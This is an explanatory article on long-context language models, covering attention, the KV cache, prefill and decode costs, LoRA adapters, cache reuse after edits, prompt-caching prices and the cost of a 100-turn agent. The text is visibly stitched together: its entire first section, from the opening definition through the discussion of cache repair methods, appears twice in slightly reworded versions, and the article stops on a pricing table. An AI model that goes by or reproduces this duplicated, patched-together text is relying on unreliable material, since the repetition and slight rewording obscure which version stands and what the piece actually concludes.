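# Long context in language models: why prompts are re-read, and whether fast weight updates could replace longer windows

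## How a language model reads and remembers a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The context is everything the model can draw on for a prediction: the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far, and any of the answer it has already written. The context window is the largest context a model accepts in one request. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that windows held one or two thousand tokens in early GPT-style models and 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3.1, and that recent commercial systems have larger ones.

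A long window does not give a model a lasting memory. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, the model retains nothing between requests. Claude Code therefore resends the system prompt, every earlier message and every tool result with each new message. How the network processes text determines how much of this repetition is unavoidable.

### From tokens to a prediction

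Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A concrete one helps here. Qwen3-8B is a small open model from Alibaba, and Qwen, the team that built it, publishes its exact dimensions. Suppose it receives this prompt:

*The meeting moved from Monday to Thursday. The meeting is on*

If each word and the full stop count as one token each, the prompt has 12 tokens. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, each with its own embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The model looks up the 12 embeddings and passes them through 36 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vectors it received.

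In the attention part, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at "on" encodes what that position needs, and the key at "Thursday" encodes what that position has to offer. Their dot product is a score for how well the two match. The value is what "Thursday" passes along if the match is good. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

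$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key (128 in Qwen3-8B). The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. To take invented numbers: if the scaled scores for "on" are 4 with "Thursday", 2 with "Monday" and 0 with the other ten tokens, the weights come out at 0.76 for "Thursday", 0.10 for "Monday" and about 0.014 for each of the rest. The output at "on" is then mostly the value of "Thursday".

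A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so "Monday" receives nothing from a later "Thursday". The model enforces this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

A layer runs this operation many times in parallel, in heads that each have their own matrices. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. This is called grouped-query attention, and it reduces how much the model has to store. The MLP then expands each position's vector from 4,096 numbers to 12,288 and brings it back to 4,096. The model's MLPs hold about 5.4 billion of the 6.95 billion weights outside the embeddings, based on the published dimensions and the total in Hugging Face's model card *Qwen3 8B GGUF*.

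After the 36th layer, the model converts the vector for the last token, "on", into a probability for each of the 151,936 possible next tokens. Ideally, "Thursday" gets the highest probability.

### Prefill, the KV cache and decode

The pass over the prompt is called the prefill. The hardware can process all 12 tokens in parallel because they are known in advance. Only the last position's output is used to predict the next token, but the keys and values computed at every position can be reused when processing later tokens. Earlier positions receive nothing from later ones, so the keys and values of the first 12 tokens stay the same whatever text comes next, and the server can store them in the KV cache. For Qwen3-8B, the cache holds 73,728 numbers per token (a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for 8 heads, in 36 layers).

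The model then writes its output in the decode phase. It feeds "Thursday" back in as token 13 and computes one query, key and value for it in each head of each layer. It compares the new query with all the keys in the cache, and adds the new key and value to the cache for use with token 14. After prefill, the model computes from the cache and no longer uses the words of the prompt. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, therefore writes the probability of an output $y$ as $\Pr(y \mid \text{cache})$ instead of $\Pr(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt.

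The cache saves computation but adds no information. Zhang (2026) points out in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* that, for a fixed model, the entry at position $i$ is a deterministic function of tokens 1 to $i$. A server could therefore discard the cache and recompute it from the text at every step, and it would get the same answer more slowly.

### Weights and context

A transformer thus stores information in two places, which *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) describes as two distinct memories. The first is the weights, the billions of numbers in the embeddings and matrices. Training sets them, and ordinary use does not change them. A provider loads one copy and runs everyone's requests through it. The second is the context, held in the KV cache. The cache belongs to one conversation and grows with every token, and the server has to rebuild it from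 the text if it has not kept a copy.

A model can pick up a task from demonstrations in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, showed the model doing this, usually from 10 to 100 demonstrations. What the model picks up this way lasts only as long as the demonstrations stay in its context.

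Changing the weights takes training, and training consists of gradient steps. Take the example sentence again. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and its loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came. If "Thursday" got a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.6; at 0.9 it would be 0.1. The gradient $\nabla \ell(W)$ gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves all the weights a small distance the other way:

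$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta \,\nabla \ell(W)$$

with $\eta$, the learning rate, setting the distance. Fine-tuning is a run of such steps on new material, starting from a model that has already been through its main training.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each fine-tuned version is as large as the original. That rules it out as a way of giving each user, let alone each document, a private version of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the remedy that most later work builds on. They freeze the original matrix $W$, of size $d \times k$, and train only a correction to it:

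$$W + BA$$

Here $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. Together they have $r(d+k)$ trainable numbers, while the full matrix has $dk$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix in Qwen3-8B and $r = 8$, the pair has 65,536 numbers and the full matrix has 16.8 million, 256 times as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing before training.

Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only the query and value matrices at rank 4. A hundred adapted models then take 354 gigabytes, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. A server can keep the base model in memory and swap adapters in and out. Merging $BA$ into $W$ keeps the model at full speed, but a merged model can serve only one adapter at a time, which is a problem if each user has their own.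 Keeping the adapters separate lets a server mix users in one batch, though the model runs somewhat slower.

A rank-8 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen3-8B contains 21.8 million numbers, exactly as many as the KV cache for 296 tokens. The two store information very differently, so their sizes don't show how much text either can hold. But the adapter stays the same size whether the document has 300 tokens or 300,000, while the cache grows with the document's length.

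### Three things that "re-reading" can mean

Complaints that language models keep re-reading their prompts run together three kinds of repetition, and they have different causes.

The transformer does not require a server to process the same prompt again in a new request; whether to do so is an engineering choice that depends on what storage costs compared with computation. Since the cache depends only on the model and the text, a server can save it and load it later. Zhang tested this on Qwen3-4B, and continuing from a saved cache gave the same 24 tokens as starting from the text. The underlying scores differed by at most 0.02 because of rounding. Providers sell this as prompt caching. The user's software still sends the whole text each time, and the server checks whether the beginning matches something it has processed recently. Stored caches take up memory and providers let them expire,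 so the prefill happens again after a long enough pause.

Full attention has to scan the cached keys and values of all previous tokens each time the model produces another, as *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) notes. This is because the softmax makes each token's weight a share of a total over all the scores, so the model cannot know that a token deserves almost no weight without first computing its score. Prompt caching doesn't avoid the scan, because the cached keys and values are what the model scans. A model can avoid it only by using a different kind of attention or by approximating full attention. The scan takes much less computation than the word "re-reading" suggests, since the model compares one new query with stored keys instead of processing the old text again.

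**Recomputing everything after an edit.** If "Thursday" in the example is changed to "Friday", the cache entries for the first six tokens remain valid. The entry for the seventh token is now wrong, and so are the entries for "The meeting is on", even though those words have not changed. Their first-layer keys and values are still correct because they depend only on the tokens themselves and their positions. From the second layer up, however, the model computed their keys and values from vectors that already contained information from "Thursday".

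Prompt caches follow the same rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both require an exact match from the first token onward, and a change anywhere means recomputing everything after it. In an example from *PCR* (2026), a server that has processed document 1 can reuse its cache for a request with documents 1 and 3. A later request with document 2 followed by document 3 gets no benefit, even if the server has processed both before, because each had different text in front of it. When a user edits a file that the model has already read, Claude Code avoids this problem by leaving the old copy in place and adding a notice of the change at the end of the conversation.

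Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report direct evidence in *Positions Are Not Facts* that later cache entries absorb information from earlier ones. They gave three models short histories in which a fact later changed. In one example, the creator of a comic-book character changed, and the model had to name the creator's employer. They hid the old fact's cache entries from attention and asked about the earlier state. Qwen3-4B still answered 74% of these questions correctly. When they recomputed the later entries with the old fact hidden and every position unchanged, its accuracy fell to 33%. The other two models lost 20 and 38 points. Shifting the existing entries to new positions made almost no difference. The later entries had therefore contained the old fact, or at least the link that the question needed. The retained information also interfered with answers about the *current* state, where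 recomputing raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 86% to 94%.

Caching passages separately and joining the caches afterwards can cause wrong answers, because each passage is processed without the ones before it. In *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, Peng, Tang and Jia (2026) tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, using four datasets. They counted only questions that a model got right after a normal prefill and wrong without the documents. With joined caches, the models got between 19% and 100% of these questions wrong. Errors were more common when the passages were similar, because a model would take a name from the wrong passage, but some remained even when the filler was prose from Thoreau's *Walden*.

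Exact results after an edit therefore require recomputation, but approximate results may not. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) scored repair methods by how much of the gap they close between answering without the documents and answering after a full prefill. Correcting only the positions closed 63% of the gap on questions about scientific papers and 21% on questions that combine several articles. CacheBlend, which recomputes about 15% of the tokens, closed 87% and 44%. These methods recover most of the documents' benefit with little computation when the answer sits in one place, but less than half when the model has to connect passages. I expect most long prompts worth worrying about to require such connections.

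## How a language model reads and remembers a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The context is everything the model can draw on for a prediction: the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far, and any of the answer it has already written. The context window is the largest context a model accepts in one request. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that windows grew from one or two thousand tokens in early GPT-style models to 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3.1, and that recent commercial systems go further.

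A long context window does not give a model lasting memory. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, the model retains nothing between requests. Claude Code therefore sends the system prompt, every earlier message and every tool result with each new message. How much of this repetition is unavoidable depends on how the network processes text.

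### From tokens to a prediction

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A concrete one helps here. Qwen3-8B is a small open model from Alibaba, and Qwen, the team that built it, publishes its exact dimensions. Suppose it receives this prompt:

*The meeting moved from Monday to Thursday. The meeting is on*

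The prompt has 12 tokens if each word and the full stop count as one token each. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, each with its own vector of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. The model looks up the 12 embeddings and passes them through 36 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) part, which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vectors it received.

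In the attention part, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at "on" with the key at "Thursday" is a score for how relevant "Thursday" is to "on". The value is what "Thursday" passes along if the score is high. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

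where $d_k$ is the length of a key (128 in Qwen3-8B). The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. To take invented numbers: if the scaled scores for "on" are 4 with "Thursday", 2 with "Monday" and 0 with the other ten tokens, the weights come out at 0.76 for "Thursday", 0.10 for "Monday" and about 0.014 for each of the rest. The output at "on" is then mostly the value of "Thursday".

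A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so "Monday" receives no information from a "Thursday" that comes later in the prompt. The model does this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

Each layer runs this operation many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own query matrix. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, reduces how much the model has to store. The MLP then expands each position's vector to 12,288 numbers and reduces it back to 4,096. Across all layers, the MLPs hold about 5.4 billion of the 6.95 billion weights outside the embeddings, based on the published dimensions and the total in Hugging Face's *Qwen3 8B GGUF* model card.

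After the 36th layer, the model converts the vector at the last token, "on", into a probability for each of the 151,936 possible next tokens. If the prediction is correct, "Thursday" has the highest probability.

### Prefill, the KV cache and decode

The pass over the prompt is called the prefill. The model has all 12 tokens from the start, so the hardware can process them in parallel. The prediction needs only the last position's output, but the keys and values computed at every position can be reused when the model processes later tokens. Earlier positions receive nothing from later ones, so the keys and values of the first 12 tokens stay the same whatever text comes next, and the server can store them in the KV cache. For Qwen3-8B, the cache holds 73,728 numbers per token (a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for 8 heads, in 36 layers).

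The model writes its output in the next phase, called decode. It feeds "Thursday" back in as token 13 and computes new queries, keys and values for it in every layer. It compares the new queries with all the keys in the cache, and adds the new keys and values to the cache for use with token 14. After prefill, the model no longer uses the words of the prompt in its calculations. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore writes the probability of an output $y$ as $\Pr(y \mid \text{cache})$ instead of $\Pr(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt.

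The cache saves computation but adds no information. Zhang (2026) points out in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* that, for a fixed model, the entry at position $i$ is a deterministic function of tokens 1 to $i$. A server could therefore discard the cache and recompute it from the text at every step, which would be slower but give the same answer.

### Weights and context

A transformer can hold information in two places, its weights and its context. *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) describes these as two distinct memories. The weights are the billions of numbers in the embeddings and matrices. Training sets them and ordinary use does not change them, so a provider can load one copy and use it for everybody's requests. The context is held in the KV cache, which grows with every token. If the server has not kept a copy of the cache, it has to rebuild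 it from the text.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which picked up tasks from demonstrations in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, while its weights stayed fixed. This is called in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the demonstrations stay in the context.

Changing the weights takes training, and training consists of gradient steps. Take the example sentence again. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and its loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came. If "Thursday" got a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.6; at 0.9 it would be 0.1. The gradient $\nabla \ell(W)$ gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves all the weights a small distance the other way:

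$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta \,\nabla \ell(W)$$

with $\eta$, the learning rate, setting the distance. Fine-tuning is a run of such steps on new material, starting from a model that has already been through its main training.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each fine-tuned version is as large as the original. That makes it hopeless as a way of giving each user, let alone each document, a private version of a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a remedy. They freeze the original matrix $W$, of size $d \times k$, and train only a correction to it:

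$$W + BA$$

Here $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, with a small rank $r$. Together they have $r(d+k)$ trainable numbers, compared with $dk$ in the full matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix in Qwen3-8B and $r = 8$, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1/256 as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect before training.

Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only the query and value matrices at rank 4. A hundred adapted models that share one base model take 354 gigabytes in all, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A server can keep the base model in memory and swap adapters in and out. Merging an adapter $BA$ into the weights $W$ keeps the model at full speed, but makes it hard to serve users with different adapters in the same batch. Keeping the adapters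 separate allows this but slows the model somewhat.

An adapter of rank 8 on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen3-8B has 21.8 million numbers, exactly as many as the KV cache of 296 tokens. The two store information in very different ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much text either can hold. But the adapter stays the same size whether it stores a document of 300 tokens or 300,000, while the cache grows with the document's length.

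### Three things that "re-reading" can mean

The complaint that language models keep re-reading their prompts runs together three kinds of repetition with different causes.

A server may process the same prompt again when a new request arrives, but the transformer doesn't require this. The cache depends only on the model and the text, so a server that kept it can load it and continue from there. Zhang tested this on Qwen3-4B, and continuing from a saved cache gave the same 24 tokens as starting from the text. Providers offer this as prompt caching. The user's software still sends the whole text each time, and the server checks whether the beginning matches something it has processed recently. Stored caches take up memory and providers let them expire, so after a long enough pause the server repeats the prefill. Whether to keep a cache or recompute it is an engineering choice that depends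 on what storage costs compared with computation.

The model also consults the whole cache for every new token. This is inherent in full attention, which must scan the keys and values of all previous tokens each time, as *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) notes. Each token's weight is its share of a softmax total over all the scores, so the model must compute a token's score even to find that it deserves almost no weight. Prompt caching doesn't help, because the model uses the cache by scanning it. Only a different kind of attention, or an approximation to full attention, avoids the scan. The scan is much lighter than "re-reading" suggests, because the model compares new queries with stored keys and does not process the old text again.

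Edits cause the remaining kind of re-reading. If "Thursday" in the example is changed to "Friday", the cache entries for the first six tokens remain valid, but the entry for the seventh is wrong. The entries for the later words "The meeting is on" are wrong too, although those words have not changed. In the first layer, their keys and values depend only on the tokens themselves and their positions. From the second layer up, the model computes them from vectors that already contain information from "Thursday".

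Prompt caches follow the same rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both require an exact match from the first token onward, so a change anywhere requires recomputing everything after it. In an example from *PCR* (2026), a server that has processed document 1 can reuse that document's cache for a request with documents 1 and 3. A later request with document 2 followed by document 3 can't reuse anything, though the server has processed both before, because each had different text in front of it. When a user edits a file that is already in the conversation, Claude Code keeps the earlier cache usable by leaving the old copy in place and adding a notice of the change at the end.

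Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, provide direct evidence that later cache entries absorb information from earlier ones. They gave three models short histories in which a fact later changed. For example, a comic-book character's creator changed, and the model had to name the creator's employer. They hid the old fact's cache entries, so that the model could no longer attend to them, and asked about the earlier state. Qwen3-4B still answered 74% of these questions correctly. When they recomputed the later entries with the old fact hidden and every position unchanged, its accuracy fell to 33%. The other two models lost about 20 and 38 points. Shifting the existing entries to new positions made almost no difference. So the later entries had been carrying the old fact, or at least the link that the question needed. They also interfered with questions about the *current*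 state, where recomputing raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 86% to 94%.

The opposite error is to cache passages separately and join the caches afterwards, so that each passage is processed without the ones before it. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026) tested this in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?*, using three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and four datasets. Of the questions that a model got right after a normal prefill but wrong without the documents, between 19% and 100% were lost when the caches were joined. The loss was usually greater when the filler passages were of the same kind as the relevant one, and on general-knowledge questions the model often took a name from the wrong passage. Some loss remained even when the filler was prose from Thoreau's *Walden*.

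Exact results after an edit therefore require recomputation, though approximate results may not. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) scored repair methods for joined caches by how much of the gap they close between answering without the documents and answering after a full prefill. Correcting only the positions closed 63% of the gap on questions about scientific papers and 21% on questions that combine several articles. The method from *CacheBlend* (2024), which recomputes 15% of the tokens, closed 87% and 44%. Connecting passages is a large part of the reason for wanting a long context, and on the questions that required it, even the *CacheBlend* method lost more than half the benefit of having the documents.

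### Moving a text from the context into the weights

All of this repetition happens because the text stays in the context. A model might instead take in a text once, through a quick change to its weights, and then answer without the text. Tandon and colleagues ask what would happen if training simply continued on the prompt, a version of this idea known as test-time training. In other proposals, a second network makes the change by turning a document into an adapter.

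If fast weight updates could store a document, a new request would need to carry only the question. Attention would run over the question and the answer so far, however long the document was. Edits would be less convenient. Changing "Thursday" would not require recomputing later cache entries, but the old day would be spread over the same matrices as everything else, so there would be no single entry to replace. Any change to the weights also makes caches computed with the old weights inexact, even where the text is the same. This problem may be mild. When Shi and colleagues had models answer from caches written by another version of the same model, most repair methods lost less than 0.02 on a quality score from 0 to 1.

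The harder doubt is whether a gradient step teaches the model a fact it can use. A step on the example sentence makes that sentence more probable, but doesn't guarantee that the model will give the right day when someone asks about the meeting in different words. Rannen-Triki and colleagues, who worked with models of up to a billion weights, expected memory in the weights to suit the style or topic of a text, and context to be better at capturing details.

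## What a growing context costs, with and without caching

Moving a document into the weights is worthwhile only if keeping it in the context uses a lot of computing resources. Prefill mainly requires arithmetic, while in decode the hardware spends most of its time reading from memory. The published dimensions of Qwen3-8B are enough to estimate both.

### Arithmetic in the prefill

Each token passes through all the weight matrices, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. For Qwen3-8B, that is 6.95 billion multiply-adds per token, excluding the embeddings, wherever the token is in the text.

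Attention does depend on position. A token with $n$ tokens in its context needs, in each query head, $n$ dot products of length 128 to get its scores, and then a weighted sum of $n$ values of the same length. That comes to $256n$ multiply-adds per head. With 32 heads in each of 36 layers, the total is

$$256\,n \times 32 \times 36 = 294{,}912\,n$$

Grouped-query attention doesn't lower this figure, because each query head still makes its own comparisons.

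At about 23,600 tokens of context, attention takes as much arithmetic per token as the weight multiplications. At position 100,000, it takes more than four times as much.

A prefill of $N$ tokens covers every position from 1 to $N$, so the average token has about $N/2$ others to attend to:

$$\text{multiply-adds} \approx 6.95\times 10^{9}\,N + 147{,}456\,N^2$$

People call attention quadratic because of the squared term, but that term is small in short prompts. In a prompt of 8,192 tokens it accounts for 15% of the arithmetic, and doubling the prompt multiplies the work by 2.3. The linear and squared terms are equal at about 47,000 tokens. At 131,072 tokens (usually written as 128K), the squared term accounts for 74%. Prefilling a prompt of that length takes 52 times as much arithmetic as prefilling the 8,192-token one, though it is only 16 times as long.

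### Memory in decode

Decode does the same kinds of calculation for each new token but uses the hardware inefficiently. During prefill, a GPU fetches a weight matrix from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens at once. During decode, it fetches the same matrix to process a single token, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Decode time therefore depends more on the number of bytes fetched than on the number of multiplications.

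Qwen3-8B caches 73,728 numbers per token, which take up 147,456 bytes at two bytes each. The same figure appears in the prefill formula by coincidence. At 131,072 tokens, the cache reaches 19.3 gigabytes (18 GiB), while the model's weights take up 16.4 gigabytes. The text, roughly 98,000 words, would fit in less than a megabyte.

To produce one output token, the GPU reads about 15.1 gigabytes of weights (everything except the input embeddings, from which it needs only one row) and then the whole cache. At about 103,000 tokens, the cache becomes larger than those weights. A 1,000-token answer about a 131,072-token document requires more than 19 terabytes of cache reads, because the GPU rereads nearly the same 19 gigabytes for each token.

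Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SnowballCost*, add these reads up over a whole response. With a prompt of $L_{\text{in}}$ tokens and an output of $L_{\text{out}}$ tokens, the decode time of a request running alone is

$$T = L_{\text{out}}\,\left(c + b\,L_{\text{in}} + d\,L_{\text{out}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the time to read the weights once, plus a fixed overhead per step, and $b$ is the time to read one token's cache entry. The last coefficient, $d$, is half of $b$, because the part of the cache that comes from the output is on average half its final size. The middle term matters most for long documents, because generating each output token requires reading the cache for the entire prompt. Feng and colleagues drop this term from their fits because their prompts were short, but note that anyone combining long inputs with long outputs has to keep it.

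They tested the formula on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which has a million-token window, running on four A800 GPUs. To get outputs of a chosen length, they stopped the model from ending its answer. With the serving software vLLM, a million-token output took 1.80 times as long as a straight-line extrapolation from 131,000 tokens predicted. With SGLang, another serving program, it took 1.67 times as long. After calibration on outputs of 131,000 and 262,000 tokens, the formula's prediction for a million tokens was within 4.3% of the measured time.

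A long context therefore slows decoding modestly when a request has the GPUs to itself. Reading the cache took 12% of decode time at 131,000 tokens and about half at a million. Inefficient software makes the slowdown much worse. On Qwen2.5-72B and four A800s, the output length at which the quadratic term equals the linear one was 1.26 million tokens with SGLang and 29,000 with the simplest attention code in the Hugging Face library. Part of that gap arose because the Hugging Face runs kept a full copy of the cache on every GPU.

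### Why a busy server suffers more

Providers rarely run one request at a time. They process many in a batch, and at each decode step the GPU reads the weights once for all of them. It can't do the same with the caches, because each request has its own. If $B$ requests with contexts of $n$ tokens run together, the bytes read per output token are

$$\frac{W}{B} + k\,n$$

where $W$ is the size of the weights and $k$ the cache per token. A larger batch shrinks the cost of the weights towards nothing and leaves the cost of the cache exactly where it was.

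Long contexts also keep the batch small, because all the caches have to fit in memory at once. After loading the weights of Qwen3-8B, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for at most 52 requests of 8,192 tokens, or 3 requests of 131,072. The GPU reads nearly the same amount per step in both cases, 78 gigabytes for the shorter requests and 73 for the longer ones, but it produces 52 tokens in the first case and 3 in the second. The longer requests therefore require reading 24.4 gigabytes per output token, about 16 times the 1.5 gigabytes for the shorter ones.

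Weight updates look most attractive here. A rank-8 adapter for the same model takes 44 megabytes. A server would have to read each user's adapter separately, just as it reads each user's cache, but the adapter is about 440 times smaller than the cache of a 131,072-token document. However, an adapter that small may not be able to hold the document.

Feng and colleagues measured the batching effect with the 7-billion-weight model on vLLM. A single request ran at 175 tokens per second when the output was 2,000 tokens long and 171 when it was 32,000. With 64 requests at once, the server produced 7,380 tokens per second at the shorter length and 3,842 at the longer one. Their fitted model explains the drop: each step takes a fixed 5.7 milliseconds, plus 0.035 milliseconds per request and about 8 nanoseconds per cached token. With 64 requests averaging 16,000 tokens, the caches hold about a million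 tokens, and reading them takes longer than the fixed part.

The provider bears most of this cost, and other users bear very little. In another test, Feng and colleagues sent 1,000 requests to Qwen2.5-72B at once and made 11 of them produce extremely long answers. The ordinary requests all finished within 105 seconds, and their median time was 57.5 seconds, compared with 54.2 seconds without the long answers. The 11 long ones then occupied the eight GPUs for nearly three more hours, while the server produced about 130 tokens per second, down from 3,700. At a fixed price per token, the provider can easily lose money during such a period.

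### Measurements at 16,000 and 256,000 tokens

The most direct evidence on long inputs comes from *You don't need long context* by Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026). They ran three large open models on Nvidia H100 GPUs, using the smallest set of machines that could hold each model and its longest cache, which was eight GPUs for Qwen 3 Coder Next and sixteen each for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. For every window size, they drew request lengths uniformly at random up to the limit and had the model write exactly 1,024 tokens per request. They then raised the number of simultaneous requests to find the highest total output the server could sustain without pushing a running request's cache out of memory. Repeated measurements varied by at most 2%.

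Going from a 16K window to a 256K window made each output token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Context lengths were spread evenly up to the window size, so the average contexts were about 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, close to the two lengths in the Qwen3-8B example.

All three ratios are well below the 16 in that example. Some of a server's work doesn't grow with the context, and newer architectures have smaller caches. Qwen 3 Coder Next uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. It still showed the steepest rise, possibly because it uses just 3 billion of its 80 billion weights for each token, which leaves the cache a larger share of the total.

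The ratios are probably higher for ordinary traffic. Belcak and colleagues cut all their requests from the beginning of one text and turned on prefix caching, so the server could keep a single copy of the cache for all of them. Real users send different documents, whose caches would fill the memory sooner and force smaller batches.

The same team also timed single requests on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. For several models, the wait for each token roughly doubled between the shortest and longest contexts. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that someone running a model alone at home notices a long context much less than a provider does.

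### What prompt caching saves

A server that keeps the KV cache between requests can skip the prefill for tokens it has already processed. Suppose a user adds 2,000 tokens to a conversation of 131,072 tokens on Qwen3-8B. Without the cache, the model must reprocess the whole conversation, which takes about 3.5 quadrillion multiply-adds. With the cache, it processes only the new tokens, each of which still attends to all the old ones, and this takes about one thirty-ninth as many multiply-adds.

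Prompt caching does not shorten decoding, and while the request runs, the old cache takes up GPU memory that other requests could use. Belcak and colleagues processed the shared text in advance and timed only the decoding, so their 3.6- to 7-fold increase is how much longer decoding takes with a long context even when prompt caching works perfectly.

Sending less text doesn't give the model less to read either. Anthropic is testing a feature called message threads, in which the server stores the conversation for about five minutes after the last response and the user's software sends only the new message. The server then puts the whole conversation back together for the model to read (Batitskaia, 2026, *A model remembers nothing*).

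OpenAI's rules for reusing a cache follow from how caching works. OpenAI requires an exact match, which covers tool definitions and its own hidden instructions as well as the conversation. The matching part must be at least 1,024 tokens long on recent models. The request must also go to the same model at the same service tier, according to OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics*. Caches are stored on individual machines, so when traffic exceeds about 15 requests a minute, some requests may go to a machine without the right cache.

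Expiry makes sense because caches are large. Keeping the cache of one 131,072-token conversation with Qwen3-8B overnight, in case the user came back, would tie up 19 gigabytes of storage. OpenAI keeps entries on recent models for at least 30 minutes after their last use and charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write them. Developers can pay 2.5 times the normal price to keep them for 12 hours. Anthropic keeps entries for five minutes at 1.25 times the input price or one hour at twice the price, and each use renews the entry for free. Both companies charge a tenth of the input price to read from the cache on most models. They charge less on some recent models, at a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2.

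At the usual rates, caching saves money from the first reuse. Processing a prompt twice costs 2 units without caching and 1.35 with it. Processing it ten times costs 10 units without caching and 2.15 with it.

Caching slightly raises the cost of a prompt that is never reused, because the user pays the write price and gets no benefit. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows this extra cost in a task where GPT-5.6 Sol answered a question about a set of documents in a single request, averaging 107,000 input tokens and 7,700 output tokens. The paper puts the cost at $0.69, compared with $0.58 at the ordinary input price. OpenAI lets developers avoid the extra charge by switching to explicit caching and marking nothing for storage.

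### The bill for a 100-turn agent

An agent is a program that lets a model act repeatedly, for example by running commands and looking at the results. Agents are the hardest case for re-reading because every action means another request. Take one that adds 2,000 tokens to its context per turn, counting both its own output and the results that come back. At turn $t$ it sends $2{,}000\,t$ tokens. Over 100 turns that makes

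$$2{,}000 \times \frac{100 \times 101}{2} = 10{,}100{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

of which only 200,000 are new.

Pham and colleagues list GPT-5.6 Sol's rates per million tokens as $4 for ordinary input, $5 for cache writes and $0.40 for cache reads. Without caching, the agent's input costs $40.40. With caching, writing the 200,000 new tokens costs $1.00 and reading the other 9.9 million costs $3.96, for a total of $4.96. Output costs $20 per million tokens either way. These are promotional rates that OpenAI promised until at least November 21, 2026, according to its price list, *Flagship models*.

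Other models give the following totals for the same agent, using the current rates from OpenAI and Anthropic and the shortest cache lifetime:

| Model | Input without caching | Input with caching | Saving factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $40.40 | $4.96 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $101.00 | $12.40 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $40.40 | $2.98 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $80.80 | $3.98 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $4.03 | $0.47 | 9 |

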